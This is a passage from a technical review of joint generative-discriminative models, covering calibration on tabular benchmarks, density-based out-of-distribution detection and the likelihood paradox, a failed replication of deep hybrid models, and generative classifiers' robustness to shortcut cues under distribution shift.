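| TabDiff | 79.7% | 0.060 | 0.479 |
| TabSyn | 83.6% | 0.058 | 0.437 |
| XGBoost | 84.0% | 0.056 | 0.389 |
| TabPFN | 85.4% | 0.047 | 0.325 |
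| TabICL | 87.4% | 0.044 | 0.290 |
| TabFM | 88.1% | 0.042 | 0.275 |

All three energy-based models have a lower ECE and a much lower NLL than the plain network, at almost the same accuracy. d'Hondt and colleagues conclude that the generative term seems to regularise the classifier, meaning it limits overfitting.

The plain network is a poor baseline, however. Its NLL of 1.523 is far worse than 0.828, the score for ignoring the features and always predicting the class frequencies. It trained for 2,000 updates on 256 rows each, so with 640 training rows, typical of the small datasets, it saw each row about 800 times. It had no early stopping, dropout or weight decay to keep it from memorising the labels. The energy-based models had none of these protections either, so joint training may have helped mainly by supplying the missing regularisation. XGBoost, which used early stopping based on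 validation loss, was better calibrated than any of the energy-based models.

The plain network also used a higher learning rate (0.001) than the JEM with energy discrepancy (0.0005) or the JEM with the usual sampler (0.0001). ECE fell with the learning rate, from 0.146 for the plain network to 0.121 and 0.077 for the two JEMs. A lower learning rate slows memorisation when the number of updates is fixed, so it could account for some of the difference in ECE.

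The two models with energy discrepancy make a fairer comparison, because they shared a learning rate and differ mainly in whether they have a cross-entropy term. On the small tables, the model without that term had the lower ECE, at 0.068 against 0.121. On the five larger tables, it had the higher ECE, at 0.024 against 0.015. Cross-entropy training seems to cause overconfidence when the network can memorise the labels, but to improve the probabilities when there is too much data to memorise.

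On these larger tables there was little calibration error to remove. The plain network was trained on each row of the largest table only about eight times, and its average ECE was 0.019. The energy-based models scored between 0.015 and 0.042, the diffusion models 0.021 and 0.023, the circuit 0.013, and XGBoost 0.010. *Energy-Based Modelling for Discrete and Mixed Data via Heat Equations* (Schröder, Ou and colleagues, 2024) had reported a lower ECE on the census table for an energy-based model than for a classifier with the same architecture and similar accuracy. That model also treated the label as a column. Here that design averaged 0.024, compared with the plain network's 0.019, so the earlier result doesn't seem to hold in general.

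On the small tables, only the diffusion models had a temperature fitted on validation data, which gave them an advantage. d'Hondt and colleagues attribute these models' ECE of about 0.06 to probabilities that come from a likelihood bound instead of a loss that training can drive to zero. The fitted temperature is at least as good an explanation. Separating the two explanations would require fitting a temperature for the plain network as well.

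ECE is biased upward in small samples, and averaging over many datasets doesn't remove the bias, so the lowest values are hard to rank. A dataset with 1,000 rows leaves 200 for testing. If a perfectly calibrated classifier spread those 200 rows evenly over five bins, with confidences from 0.55 to 0.95, its ECE would average about 0.05. The models with an ECE between 0.042 and 0.060 may therefore all be close to calibrated. Their NLLs, which range from 0.275 to 0.479, are a much better guide to the quality of their probabilities.

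### Why foundation models do well

TabICL is the best calibrated joint model on the small tables, but this doesn't show that modelling the inputs helps. Its label probabilities come from a classifier that works the same way whether or not the model also generates rows, and TabFM reached a slightly lower ECE as a classifier alone.

A more likely reason is the pretraining. On each synthetic table, the network predicts hidden labels from the labelled rows, and it is trained with a loss that is lower when its probabilities are more accurate. It does best by approximating the posterior predictive distribution, which here is an average over all the processes that could have produced the table. The plain network instead predicts from a single setting of its parameters.

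*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found almost the same calibration on 49 datasets, with an average ECE of 0.043 for TabPFN and 0.042 for TabICL. When the study replaced TabICL's output layer with a rule that compares each row's internal representation with a typical example of each class, accuracy fell by only one percentage point, but ECE rose to 0.463. The internal representation thus separates the classes well, but good probabilities also depend on the output layer trained with it. The advantage extends beyond ordinary tables. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), foundation models classified features that other networks had extracted, and the best had an ECE of 0.019, compared with 0.037 for the best classical method.

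Real data don't include the true probabilities, so all these figures depend on noisy estimates. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) avoided this problem by simulating patients whose true risks were known. The study compared three foundation models with a penalised logistic regression in 48 main scenarios, with 200 to 3,000 training patients and event rates of 3%, 10% or 30%. In 44 scenarios, TabPFN-3.5's calibration error was equivalent to that of logistic regression, within a margin fixed in advance. In the other 4, it was lower. Those 4 scenarios all had 200 training patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events.

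TabICLv2 was also better in those four scenarios, but worse in the four with 3,000 patients and the same event rate, where its average predicted risk was about 2.3% instead of 3%. Its developers divide the logits by 0.9, which makes every prediction slightly more extreme. When Ebrahim removed this setting in scenarios with an event rate of 10%, the calibration error fell, by up to about half with 3,000 patients. Across another 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the foundation models had clearly lower error than logistic regression in 25 to 38% and clearly higher error in none. These models are strong classifiers for small tables, but a simple discriminative model is often about as well calibrated.

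### Better samples and worse classification

On the larger tables in the study by d'Hondt and colleagues, the best generators were often not good classifiers, which suggests that a better model of the inputs does not necessarily lead to better label probabilities. They scored generation from 0, for columns drawn independently, to 1, for real rows. TabDiff scored 0.86 but had the lowest accuracy of all the joint models, at 81.3%. The JEM with energy discrepancy scored only 0.48, and another classifier could easily tell its rows from real ones, but the JEM had an accuracy of 85.4% and a lower ECE than TabDiff.

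Longer training worsened the conflict between generation and prediction. Between 500 and 8,000 passes through the larger tables, TabDiff's generation score rose from 0.32 to 0.90, while its prediction score, which combines accuracy, ranking and the Brier score, fell from 0.34 to 0.25. d'Hondt and colleagues explain that as the model fits the data better, its likelihood bound separates the classes less.

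The training loss helps explain how this can happen. It measures how well the network restores every column, and the label is only one clue. In the census data, the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Early in training, it may be a useful clue to the person's occupation. Later, the network can learn to predict occupation from education, age and working hours, so changing the label changes the denoising error less. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in their image-token models, which became worse classifiers as the models got larger.

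With exact likelihoods, this wouldn't hurt classification, because the remaining differences between the labels would be the evidence that Bayes' rule uses. But the diffusion classifier uses an approximate score that weights all noise levels equally. As the differences between labels shrink, errors in this score can more easily change how the labels rank. TabDiff's training has no classification term to prevent this. The study doesn't measure these differences during training, so this explanation is untested.

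On the small tables, longer training improved both scores, from 0.10 to 0.69 for generation and from 0.15 to 0.45 for prediction. The number of updates may explain the contrast with the largest table. TabDiff processes 4,096 rows at a time, so each pass gives one update on a small table and 16 on the largest. This means 8,000 passes through a small table give about as many updates as 500 passes through the largest one, at which point the decline there was only beginning.

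A user who needs both a classifier and a generator can avoid the conflict by training two separate models. d'Hondt and colleagues found that such a pair was at least as good as the best joint model in most cases. For example, on small tables with little computation, XGBoost and a probabilistic circuit together scored 0.64 overall, compared with 0.53 for the circuit alone. A joint model did better than a pair only on small tables with a medium amount of computation, where TabICL was both the best classifier and the best generator at that level of computation.

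## Does a low input density reveal predictions that should not be trusted?

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using input density to guard against unreliable predictions. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* explains that a network may become unreliable when new inputs differ greatly from its training data. It describes a way to measure how novel an input is and demonstrates it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The reject rule for hybrid flows uses the same reasoning. Where p(x) is low, the classifier saw few examples, so there is little reason to trust its predictions.

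The rule works only if unfamiliar inputs get lower densities than familiar ones. In 2018, researchers found that deep generative models often give unfamiliar inputs higher densities instead.

### Confidence far from the training data

The softmax alone can't replace the density check. Most image classifiers apply the function max(0, t), called ReLU, to their internal values. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks become almost certain of some class when an input is moved far enough in nearly any direction.

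A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function. If we multiply an input x by a growing factor α, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class k is

f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants of that region. The gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to α, so the confidence approaches 100%. The only exceptions are regions where two classes have identical v_k, which hardly ever happens in a trained network, and a few directions in which two classes tie exactly. Suppose that the gap between two classes is 0.5α. The confidence is then 73% at α = 2 and 99.995% at α = 20. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 4 only moves the second figure out to α = 80.

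Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in its prediction. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Scaling can push brightness values outside the valid range, but when the researchers clipped them back into it, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. Overconfidence was milder on real pictures. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images and 80.0% on the house numbers of SVHN, which belong to none of its ten classes.

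Some discriminative classifiers do become less confident far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training input x_l. Far from all training inputs, every term approaches zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. Training can also make a ReLU network less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, altered them slightly to make the network as confident as possible, and trained it to give equal probabilities on the altered images. This lowered the average confidence on SVHN from 80.0% to 26.3% with no loss of accuracy. The average confidence was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the CIFAR-10 training images.

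A generative classifier can be just as overconfident, as it was in the two-class example at x = 10, but its density there was close to zero, so the density check would have flagged that input.

### House numbers with a higher density than photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the check on real images. They trained the flow model Glow on one dataset and computed the density it assigned to images from others. Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher density.

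| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | A single constant colour | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (digits) | 1.833 |

The model needed about 3,300 fewer bits to encode a house number than a photograph of the kind it was trained on, even though its training data contained no house numbers. The whole distribution of SVHN densities was shifted upwards, so the result was not due to a few odd images. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders had the same problem. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had the higher density throughout training.

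The effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density. The experiment with the hybrid flow and the reject rule used this easier direction, training on SVHN and testing on CIFAR-10.

### Why simple images get high densities

A model can show this behaviour even when its density is exactly right. Suppose that familiar inputs consist of 3,072 independent numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, and that the model's density matches this distribution exactly. Unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but a variance of 0.8. Their average log-density under the model exceeds that of familiar inputs by ½ × 0.2 × 3,072, or about 307 nats. The log-density of familiar inputs has a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so practically every unfamiliar input has a higher density than practically every familiar one.

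Nalisnick and colleagues explain the SVHN result in this way. If familiar data p* and unfamiliar data q have the same mean, then

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[ H (Σ_q − Σ_p*) ]

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, H contains the second derivatives of log p at the mean, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Where log p curves downwards, data with less variance get a higher density. The pixel values of SVHN do have roughly the same means as those of CIFAR-10, with 11 to 21% less variance, depending on the colour channel. The researchers also pulled the pixels of ordinary images towards a middle grey, and the densities rose as predicted.

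The formula is a rough approximation, and they could evaluate it only for flows whose determinant is the same for every image. For these flows, it predicts a higher density for SVHN regardless of the weights. In an ordinary Glow, SVHN's density was higher mostly because of the determinant, which varies between images. But the flows with a constant determinant also assigned SVHN a higher density, so the determinant can't be the whole cause.

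In the example with 3,072 numbers, familiar inputs lie about 55.4 from the centre and unfamiliar ones about 49.6. The centre has the highest density, but the chance of drawing a point near it is negligible because so little space surrounds it. Nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell, part of the *typical set*. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, notes that unfamiliar data closer to the peak can therefore have a higher likelihood than the training data. This suggests rejecting inputs whose density is either too high or too low. Such a test would separate the two groups in the example almost perfectly, but it fails if unfamiliar inputs have ordinary densities.

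Simple images, such as the constant image in the table, are easy to compress, whatever pictures the compression program was designed for. Much of a density model's score similarly depends on how predictable each pixel is from its neighbours, and the smooth backgrounds of house numbers make their pixels easier to predict. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows mainly learn such local correlations between pixels, along with general ways of turning images into noise that aren't specific to the training set. Detection improved when they changed the coupling layers so that the flow had to rely more on what the pictures show. They also concluded that the properties that let flows generate sharp images can make detection worse.

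None of this explains why a model that assigns higher density to house numbers than to photographs never generates house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari et al., 2024) addresses this question. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with very high density can still contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough. The SVHN gap of 3,300 bits corresponds to a density ratio of about 10⁹⁹³. If the region around house numbers were 20 times narrower than the region around photographs in 1,000 directions, its volume would be smaller by a factor of 10¹³⁰¹, and the model would still generate photographs about 10³⁰⁸ times as often as house numbers.

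The paper estimates the *local intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of directions in which the images near a given image can vary. This dimension is low for simple images. The paper's test accepts an input only if both the density and this dimension are high enough, and it clearly beat a test of density alone. Different estimators give very different dimensions for the same images, but the test probably needs only the images' ranking by dimension.

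### Densities depend on how the input is written down

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density can't guarantee detection, because densities change with the coordinates. Suppose that an input is a single brightness x between 0 and 1, with density 2x. A dark input of 0.1 has a density of 0.2 and a bright one of 0.9 has a density of 1.8, so a density check would reject the dark one first. We could equally well store the fourth power, u = x⁴. No information is lost, since x is the fourth root of u. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of u is

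2x / (4x³) = 1 / (2x²)

which is 50 for the dark input and 0.62 for the bright one. The check would now reject the bright input first. If we store x² instead, every input has a density of exactly 1, and the check can't reject anything.

The argument applies even to pixel coordinates, because image formats store brightness on a curved scale for convenience, and nothing about that scale makes density a measure of familiarity. It has less force for text and other discrete data, where each input has a probability that doesn't change when we rename the inputs. But typicality is still a problem there. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, even though that sequence will almost certainly never occur.

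The label probabilities don't have this weakness, because the factor by which the density changes cancels in Bayes' rule. It also cancels in the ratio between p(x) and a second density of the same input, such as one for images in general. This ratio compares two explanations of an input, but someone has to choose the second density, which defines the alternative to "familiar".

### Do labels help?

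Labels could help by showing the model which differences matter. *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao and Zhang, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of coloured digits. A digit 2 in a new colour is familiar if the labels are "1", "2" and "3", but unfamiliar if they are "red" and "blue". A density fitted without labels cannot distinguish these cases.

The usual measure of detection is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A value near 0 means the score almost always ranks the unfamiliar input higher.

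Suppose three familiar inputs score 9, 7 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 8 and 2. The familiar input scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it can make a detector look more useful than it is. When Hein and colleagues used the confidence of their ordinary CIFAR-10 network to detect house numbers from SVHN, the AUROC was 0.85. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the network also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

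Grathwohl and colleagues compared three scores for models trained on CIFAR-10: the log-density, the highest class probability, and a score based on how quickly the density changes around the image. The blends are mixtures of CIFAR-10 images, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Score and model | SVHN | Blends | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p(x), Glow without labels | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
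| log p(x), Glow with labels | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| log p(x), JEM | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Highest p(y\|x), ordinary classifier | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Highest p(y\|x), Glow with labels | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Highest p(y\|x), JEM | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Density gradient, Glow without labels | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Density gradient, JEM | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

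Labels alone barely improved Glow's density. JEM's density is much better, but labels can't be the main reason, because an earlier energy-based model that Grathwohl and colleagues included, with far lower accuracy as a classifier, already reached 0.63 on SVHN. Energy-based training seems to matter more, perhaps because it lowers the density of sampled images that don't look like the training set.

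Even so, JEM's class probabilities detected unfamiliar images better than its density did on all four datasets. The ordinary classifier, which has no trained density, beat JEM's density on three of them. JEM's advantage over the ordinary classifier is large only on CelebA, where its highest class probability scored 0.79 against the classifier's 0.62. Generative training may therefore help detection mostly by changing the classifier's confidence. One dataset is weak evidence for this, especially because results for ordinary classifiers vary between studies. An ordinary network's confidence separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.85 in the work of Hein and colleagues and 0.93 in the JEM paper.

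The gradient score is −‖∂ log p(x)/∂x‖. Grathwohl and colleagues reason that the density should change rapidly around an isolated peak, so an image with a high density outside the typical set would get a low score. The score worked well for JEM, but the reasoning doesn't hold in general. For a standard normal distribution, the gradient's length equals the distance from the centre, so the score ranks inputs exactly as the density does and is highest at the centre, the least typical point. With Glow, the score detected house numbers almost perfectly but tended to rank blends and faces above in-distribution images.

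### A perfect score and an attempt to repeat it

If pixel densities mostly describe backgrounds and textures, one can instead model the density of the features that a classifier extracts. *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (2020) did this by attaching a normalizing flow to a classifier. Cao and Zhang developed the design further and called it a deep hybrid model, a name that Kuleshov and Ermon had already used for a different design.

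A Wide ResNet turns the image x into a shorter list of features h. A linear layer computes the class probabilities from h, and a flow computes the density p(h). Training maximises log p(y | x) + λ log p(h), with λ = 0.06 for images. To treat p(h) as a stand-in for p(x), Cao and Zhang want the network to roughly preserve distances:

(1/L) ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h₁ − h₂‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖

If L is close to 1, the network hardly stretches or compresses the data space, so it changes the data's density little. The experiments used spectral normalisation to keep L small, which scales down a layer's weights whenever the layer's largest stretching factor exceeds a limit. The table gives averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10.

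| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 96.0% | 0.024 | 0.923 | 0.868 |
| Ten classifiers averaged | 96.7% | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.921 |
| Flow on features, no spectral normalisation | 96.2% | 0.023 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Deep hybrid model | 96.3% | 0.022 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They also reported perfect detection for a model trained on CIFAR-100 and for a text classifier given requests outside its scope. But calibration barely changed. The model with perfect detection lowered the ECE by 0.002, while averaging ten ordinary classifiers more than halved it.

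The theory behind the method has gaps. The theorem assumes that each block of the network adds a change with a stretching factor below 1, but Cao and Zhang set the limit to 6 for images because their estimate of the factor is much too high for convolutional layers. The network also compresses each image into fewer numbers, so it can't preserve distances between all possible images. At best it could preserve them between images that resemble the training data, and unfamiliar images may not resemble it.

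Cao and Zhang did not release their code, so others had to rebuild the model from the description. In a master's thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models*, Schlumbom (2024) tried many settings without reaching perfect detection. One well-tuned version had an AUROC of 0.974 on SVHN and 0.906 on CIFAR-100, which is better than the single ordinary classifier in the original paper and slightly worse than the average of ten. In *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Schlumbom and Frank (2025) conclude that a score of 100% is impossible on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The perfect results shouldn't count as evidence for joint models unless someone reproduces them.

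The replication also showed why the method is fragile. The flow rewards high densities of h, which the feature network can produce by squeezing all features closer together. Halving the scale of all 640 features in a Wide ResNet of this size raises log p(h) by 640 × log 2, or 444 nats, without modeling the images any better. In an ordinary flow, the determinant would cancel this gain exactly, but the deep hybrid model leaves out the determinant of the feature network. It can therefore improve its score by changing coordinates, as in Le Lan and Dinh's argument.

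Schlumbom observed this collapse. With a spectral limit of 3, the features had a standard deviation of 0.204. With a limit of 0.95, which is closer to what the theorem requires, the standard deviation fell to 0.042 and detection got worse. Cao and Zhang had themselves warned that a limit can be too strict. Schlumbom suggests choosing the smallest limit that doesn't reduce the spread of the features, which can be done without unfamiliar images.

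The thesis also reports results on a practical task from New Zealand, telling invasive stink bugs from closely related local species in photographs. Detection was poor compared with detection on the standard benchmarks. The bugs look very similar, and a real monitoring system would have to handle such cases.

### Reading more from the model than its density

Recent methods keep the generative model but replace the raw density with another measurement. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses continuous normalizing flows, which carry an image to noise along a smooth path instead of through a stack of layers. It found that these flows turn unfamiliar images into noise that is very unusual in ways the likelihood doesn't capture.

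For example, a list of 3,072 numbers, half of them +1 and half −1, has a squared length of 3,072. That is the average for draws from a standard normal distribution, so a test for typical density would accept the list. But the list is clearly not 3,072 normal draws, which would almost never be exactly 1 or −1. The flow turns a single image into thousands of numbers, enough to test whether they look like independent draws from the expected distribution. Bomatter and colleagues build such a test. It needs no examples of unfamiliar data and lets the user fix the rate of false alarms, and they found no bias towards simple images. The false-alarm rate should hold as long as the flow turns familiar images into normal noise.

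Diffusion models offer measurements other than density. One detector uses the gradient of the log-density at many points along the path from image to noise, and *EigenScore* (2025) uses covariances from the diffusion model. These methods weaken the case against generative models as detectors, since a model whose density ranks images wrongly can still contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar ones. However, they don't support the original idea that p(x) alone would be enough. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes deep generative models as weaker detectors than dedicated discriminative ones, and attributes this to the likelihood paradox. It also notes that computing the likelihood of a continuous flow takes many passes through the network.

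### Mistakes on familiar inputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many wrong predictions. In Cao and Zhang's experiment with CIFAR-100 as the training set, a detector with an AUROC of 1 would, at some threshold, accept every familiar test image and reject every unfamiliar one. The classifier was right on 81.3% of the familiar images, so the detector would also accept the 18.7% that were misclassified. Most of these images probably resemble several classes, which p(x) does not measure.

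Rejecting familiar images with low densities could also remove ones that are easy to classify, since the greying experiment suggests that high-contrast photographs have lower densities than low-contrast ones. None of these experiments tested whether familiar images with low densities are misclassified more often.

Cao and Zhang suggest using the product of p(x) and the highest class probability instead of p(x) alone. With 100 classes, the highest probability lies between 0.01 and 1, so it can change the log of the product by at most 4.6 nats. If the 640 features followed a standard normal distribution, the log-density would vary by about 18 nats from one familiar image to the next. An image on which the classifier is guessing could therefore easily score higher than one on which it is almost certain. A system that has to catch mistakes on both ambiguous and unfamiliar images needs separate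 thresholds for the highest class probability and p(x).

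## Do joint models stay accurate and calibrated when the data change?

A detector can at best signal that inputs have become unfamiliar. The user still has to decide whether to trust the classifier on the new data. That depends on which part of p(x, y) has changed, and it helps to know whether the labels cause the inputs or the other way around.

### What stays fixed when the data change

A tumour changes how a mammogram looks, so the label causes the input, and p(x | y) should stay fixed when cancer becomes more or less common. In lending, the input causes the label, because a bank's rules turn an applicant's income and debts into an approval or a refusal. Those rules, p(y | x), stay fixed when a different group of people applies.

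*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) built on this distinction by assuming that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns it into its effect. When inputs cause labels, p(x) then carries no information about p(y | x), so unlabelled inputs can't help a classifier. Unlabelled inputs can help when labels cause inputs, because p(x) may then carry information about p(y | x).

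The causal direction suggests modelling p(x | y) when labels cause inputs and p(y | x) when inputs cause labels, but it matters mainly when there are many unlabelled inputs or the model is misspecified. If the class frequencies change, a discriminative classifier can be corrected in the same way as a generative one. If only p(x) changes, any model with the right p(y | x) stays right, whichever factorisation it uses.

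The kind of change also determines which remedy makes sense. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats changes in the inputs and changes in the class frequencies as separate hypotheses with separate remedies. If only the inputs change, we can weight each training example by p_new(x) / p_old(x), provided the old data cover everything in the new data. A joint model could in principle supply these densities, but for images, tiny errors per dimension would distort the weights as badly as they distort the odds between classes.

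*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warns that without new labels, nobody can test whether p(y | x) has stayed fixed, so a system that relies on this may fail silently. A generative model can rely on other assumptions, such as a fixed p(x | y), which are often easier to test. In the two-class example with means −1 and +1, if only the class frequencies change, the average input stays between −1 and +1, so an average of 1.5 means something else must have changed. The paper adds that generative approaches are even more fragile than discriminative ones when the model is misspecified.

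Many real shifts also break the assumption that p(x | y) is fixed. Most photographs of ducks show water, so a classifier can learn to recognise ducks by the water. When someone photographs ducks in a car park, p(x | duck) has changed, and a generative classifier has no obvious advantage. Performance then depends on how heavily the classifier relies on the background.

### Five tests with misleading cues

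In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks. Three of them have a cue that usually goes with the label but is sometimes misleading. In Waterbirds, the classifier has to tell land birds from water birds, and the cue is the background. In CelebA, it has to tell whether a person is blond, and the cue is gender, because the dataset contains very few blond men. In CivilComments, it has to tell whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is a mention of a demographic group. For these three, the researchers report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, such as blond men. Camelyon consists of tissue slides, with training slides from three hospitals and test slides from another. FMoW consists of satellite images, with test images from later years than the training images, and the researchers report accuracy in the worst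 region.

The generative classifiers were diffusion models for images and a label-first language model for text. The discriminative ones were ResNets and a transformer encoder. The researchers trained all of them from scratch and chose their settings without using shifted data. They also tried three discriminative methods meant to reduce reliance on such cues. In the table, "ordinary" means plain cross-entropy training, and "best discriminative" is the highest score among the four discriminative methods.

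| Benchmark | Familiar data, ordinary | Familiar data, generative | Shifted data, ordinary | Shifted data, best discriminative | Shifted data, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

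The generative classifier did best on shifted data in all five benchmarks, although its lead ranged from half a point on CelebA to 46 points on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds and FMoW, it followed the same trend as the discriminative models, whose accuracy on shifted data rises with their accuracy on familiar data. On CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon, it did better on shifted data than discriminative models that were equally accurate on familiar data. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamentally different kind of classifier.

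Class frequencies may explain part of the result on CelebA and CivilComments. The paper's general method multiplies p(x | y) by p(y), but the two classifiers, as described, choose the label with the highest p(x | y), which treats all labels as equally common. Blond hair and toxic comments are the rarer labels in these datasets, so leaving out p(y) helps the groups that ordinary classifiers get wrong. The best discriminative method on both datasets trains on equal numbers from each class, which has a similar effect. On CelebA, its accuracy on the worst group was within half a point of the generative classifier's, and it was 2.9 points more accurate on familiar data.

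Waterbirds and Camelyon provide stronger evidence. The diffusion models worked on images compressed by a pretrained autoencoder, so they may have benefited indirectly from extra data. When Li and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, accuracy on shifted data fell to 61.7% on Waterbirds, still almost twice the best discriminative score, and rose to 93.8% on Camelyon. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds.

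However, most developers would start from a pretrained network. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for CelebA. Pretraining helped but did not significantly close the gap. They did not report this comparison for Waterbirds, where the gap is largest.

### Why modelling every feature might help

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p(y | x). Once a network classifies ducks on water with 99.9% confidence, each of those pictures gives a gradient of only 0.001 at that logit. The pictures then do little to teach the network the shape of a duck, and it can memorise the few ducks on land. A generative model's loss still depends on how well it models the beak and feathers of every duck, however well it has modelled the water.

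Measurements on CivilComments fit this account. In the discriminative model, the gradients for comments that follow the misleading pattern soon vanished, and those for the exceptions decayed later. In the generative model, the gradients for both groups stayed similar in size and grew slightly during training.

If modelling the inputs helped only by producing better features, a hybrid model should benefit too. Li and colleagues tested this by training the same language model with three objectives. Their hybrid is a label-last model with λ = 1.

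| Training objective | Familiar data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| log p(y \| x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| log p(x) + log p(y \| x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| log p(x \| y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Adding log p(x) made no real difference. The hybrid is also a joint model, so this result counts against the idea that any joint model will cope better with shift. The hybrid can still predict the label from the misleading cue alone. The generative version differs in both its class frequencies and its objective, so the table doesn't show how much of its 26-point gain comes from learning p(x | y). Applying the same class frequencies to all three models would separate the two effects.

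### A toy problem that either method can win

The researchers also compared linear discriminant analysis (LDA) with logistic regression on a constructed problem with two labels, −1 and +1. A core feature follows a normal distribution whose mean is the label and whose standard deviation is σ. A misleading cue has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. Another 1,024 features are noise.

With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone can classify nearly every example. LDA gave the cue almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on the cue until it had thousands of examples. With so many features, a small training set is easy to separate perfectly. Logistic regression then tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, and both the cue and the noise can widen that margin.

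With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on familiar data and on the examples with a misleading cue, partly because it models the cue as normal when the cue takes only two values. LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within each class. The core feature therefore contributes 2x / σ² to the log-odds, or 5.6 for a typical value of x = 1. With unlimited data, the cue adds or subtracts 4.4, but the correct amount is log 9, or 2.2. As a result, LDA would get 37% of the examples with a misleading cue wrong, compared with 16% for the correct log-odds, which logistic regression can represent exactly. At σ = 0.15 this misspecification is harmless, because the core feature typically contributes 89.

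Li and colleagues varied the strength of the cue and the noise, using 32 training examples. When there was little noise, discriminative training did better on both familiar and shifted data. When there was a lot, generative training did better on both. In between, logistic regression often did better on familiar data and LDA on shifted data. CelebA and CivilComments show this mixed pattern. The advantage of generative training under shift thus depends on a core feature that predicts the label reliably, and on noise or cues that mislead a discriminative classifier.

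### Shape, texture and blur

In an earlier study, *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three large text-to-image models into classifiers and tested them on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy pictures. One set combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. *Shape bias* is the share of decisions that follow the shape, out of those that follow either the shape or the texture.

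| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen (diffusion) | 99% | 71% |
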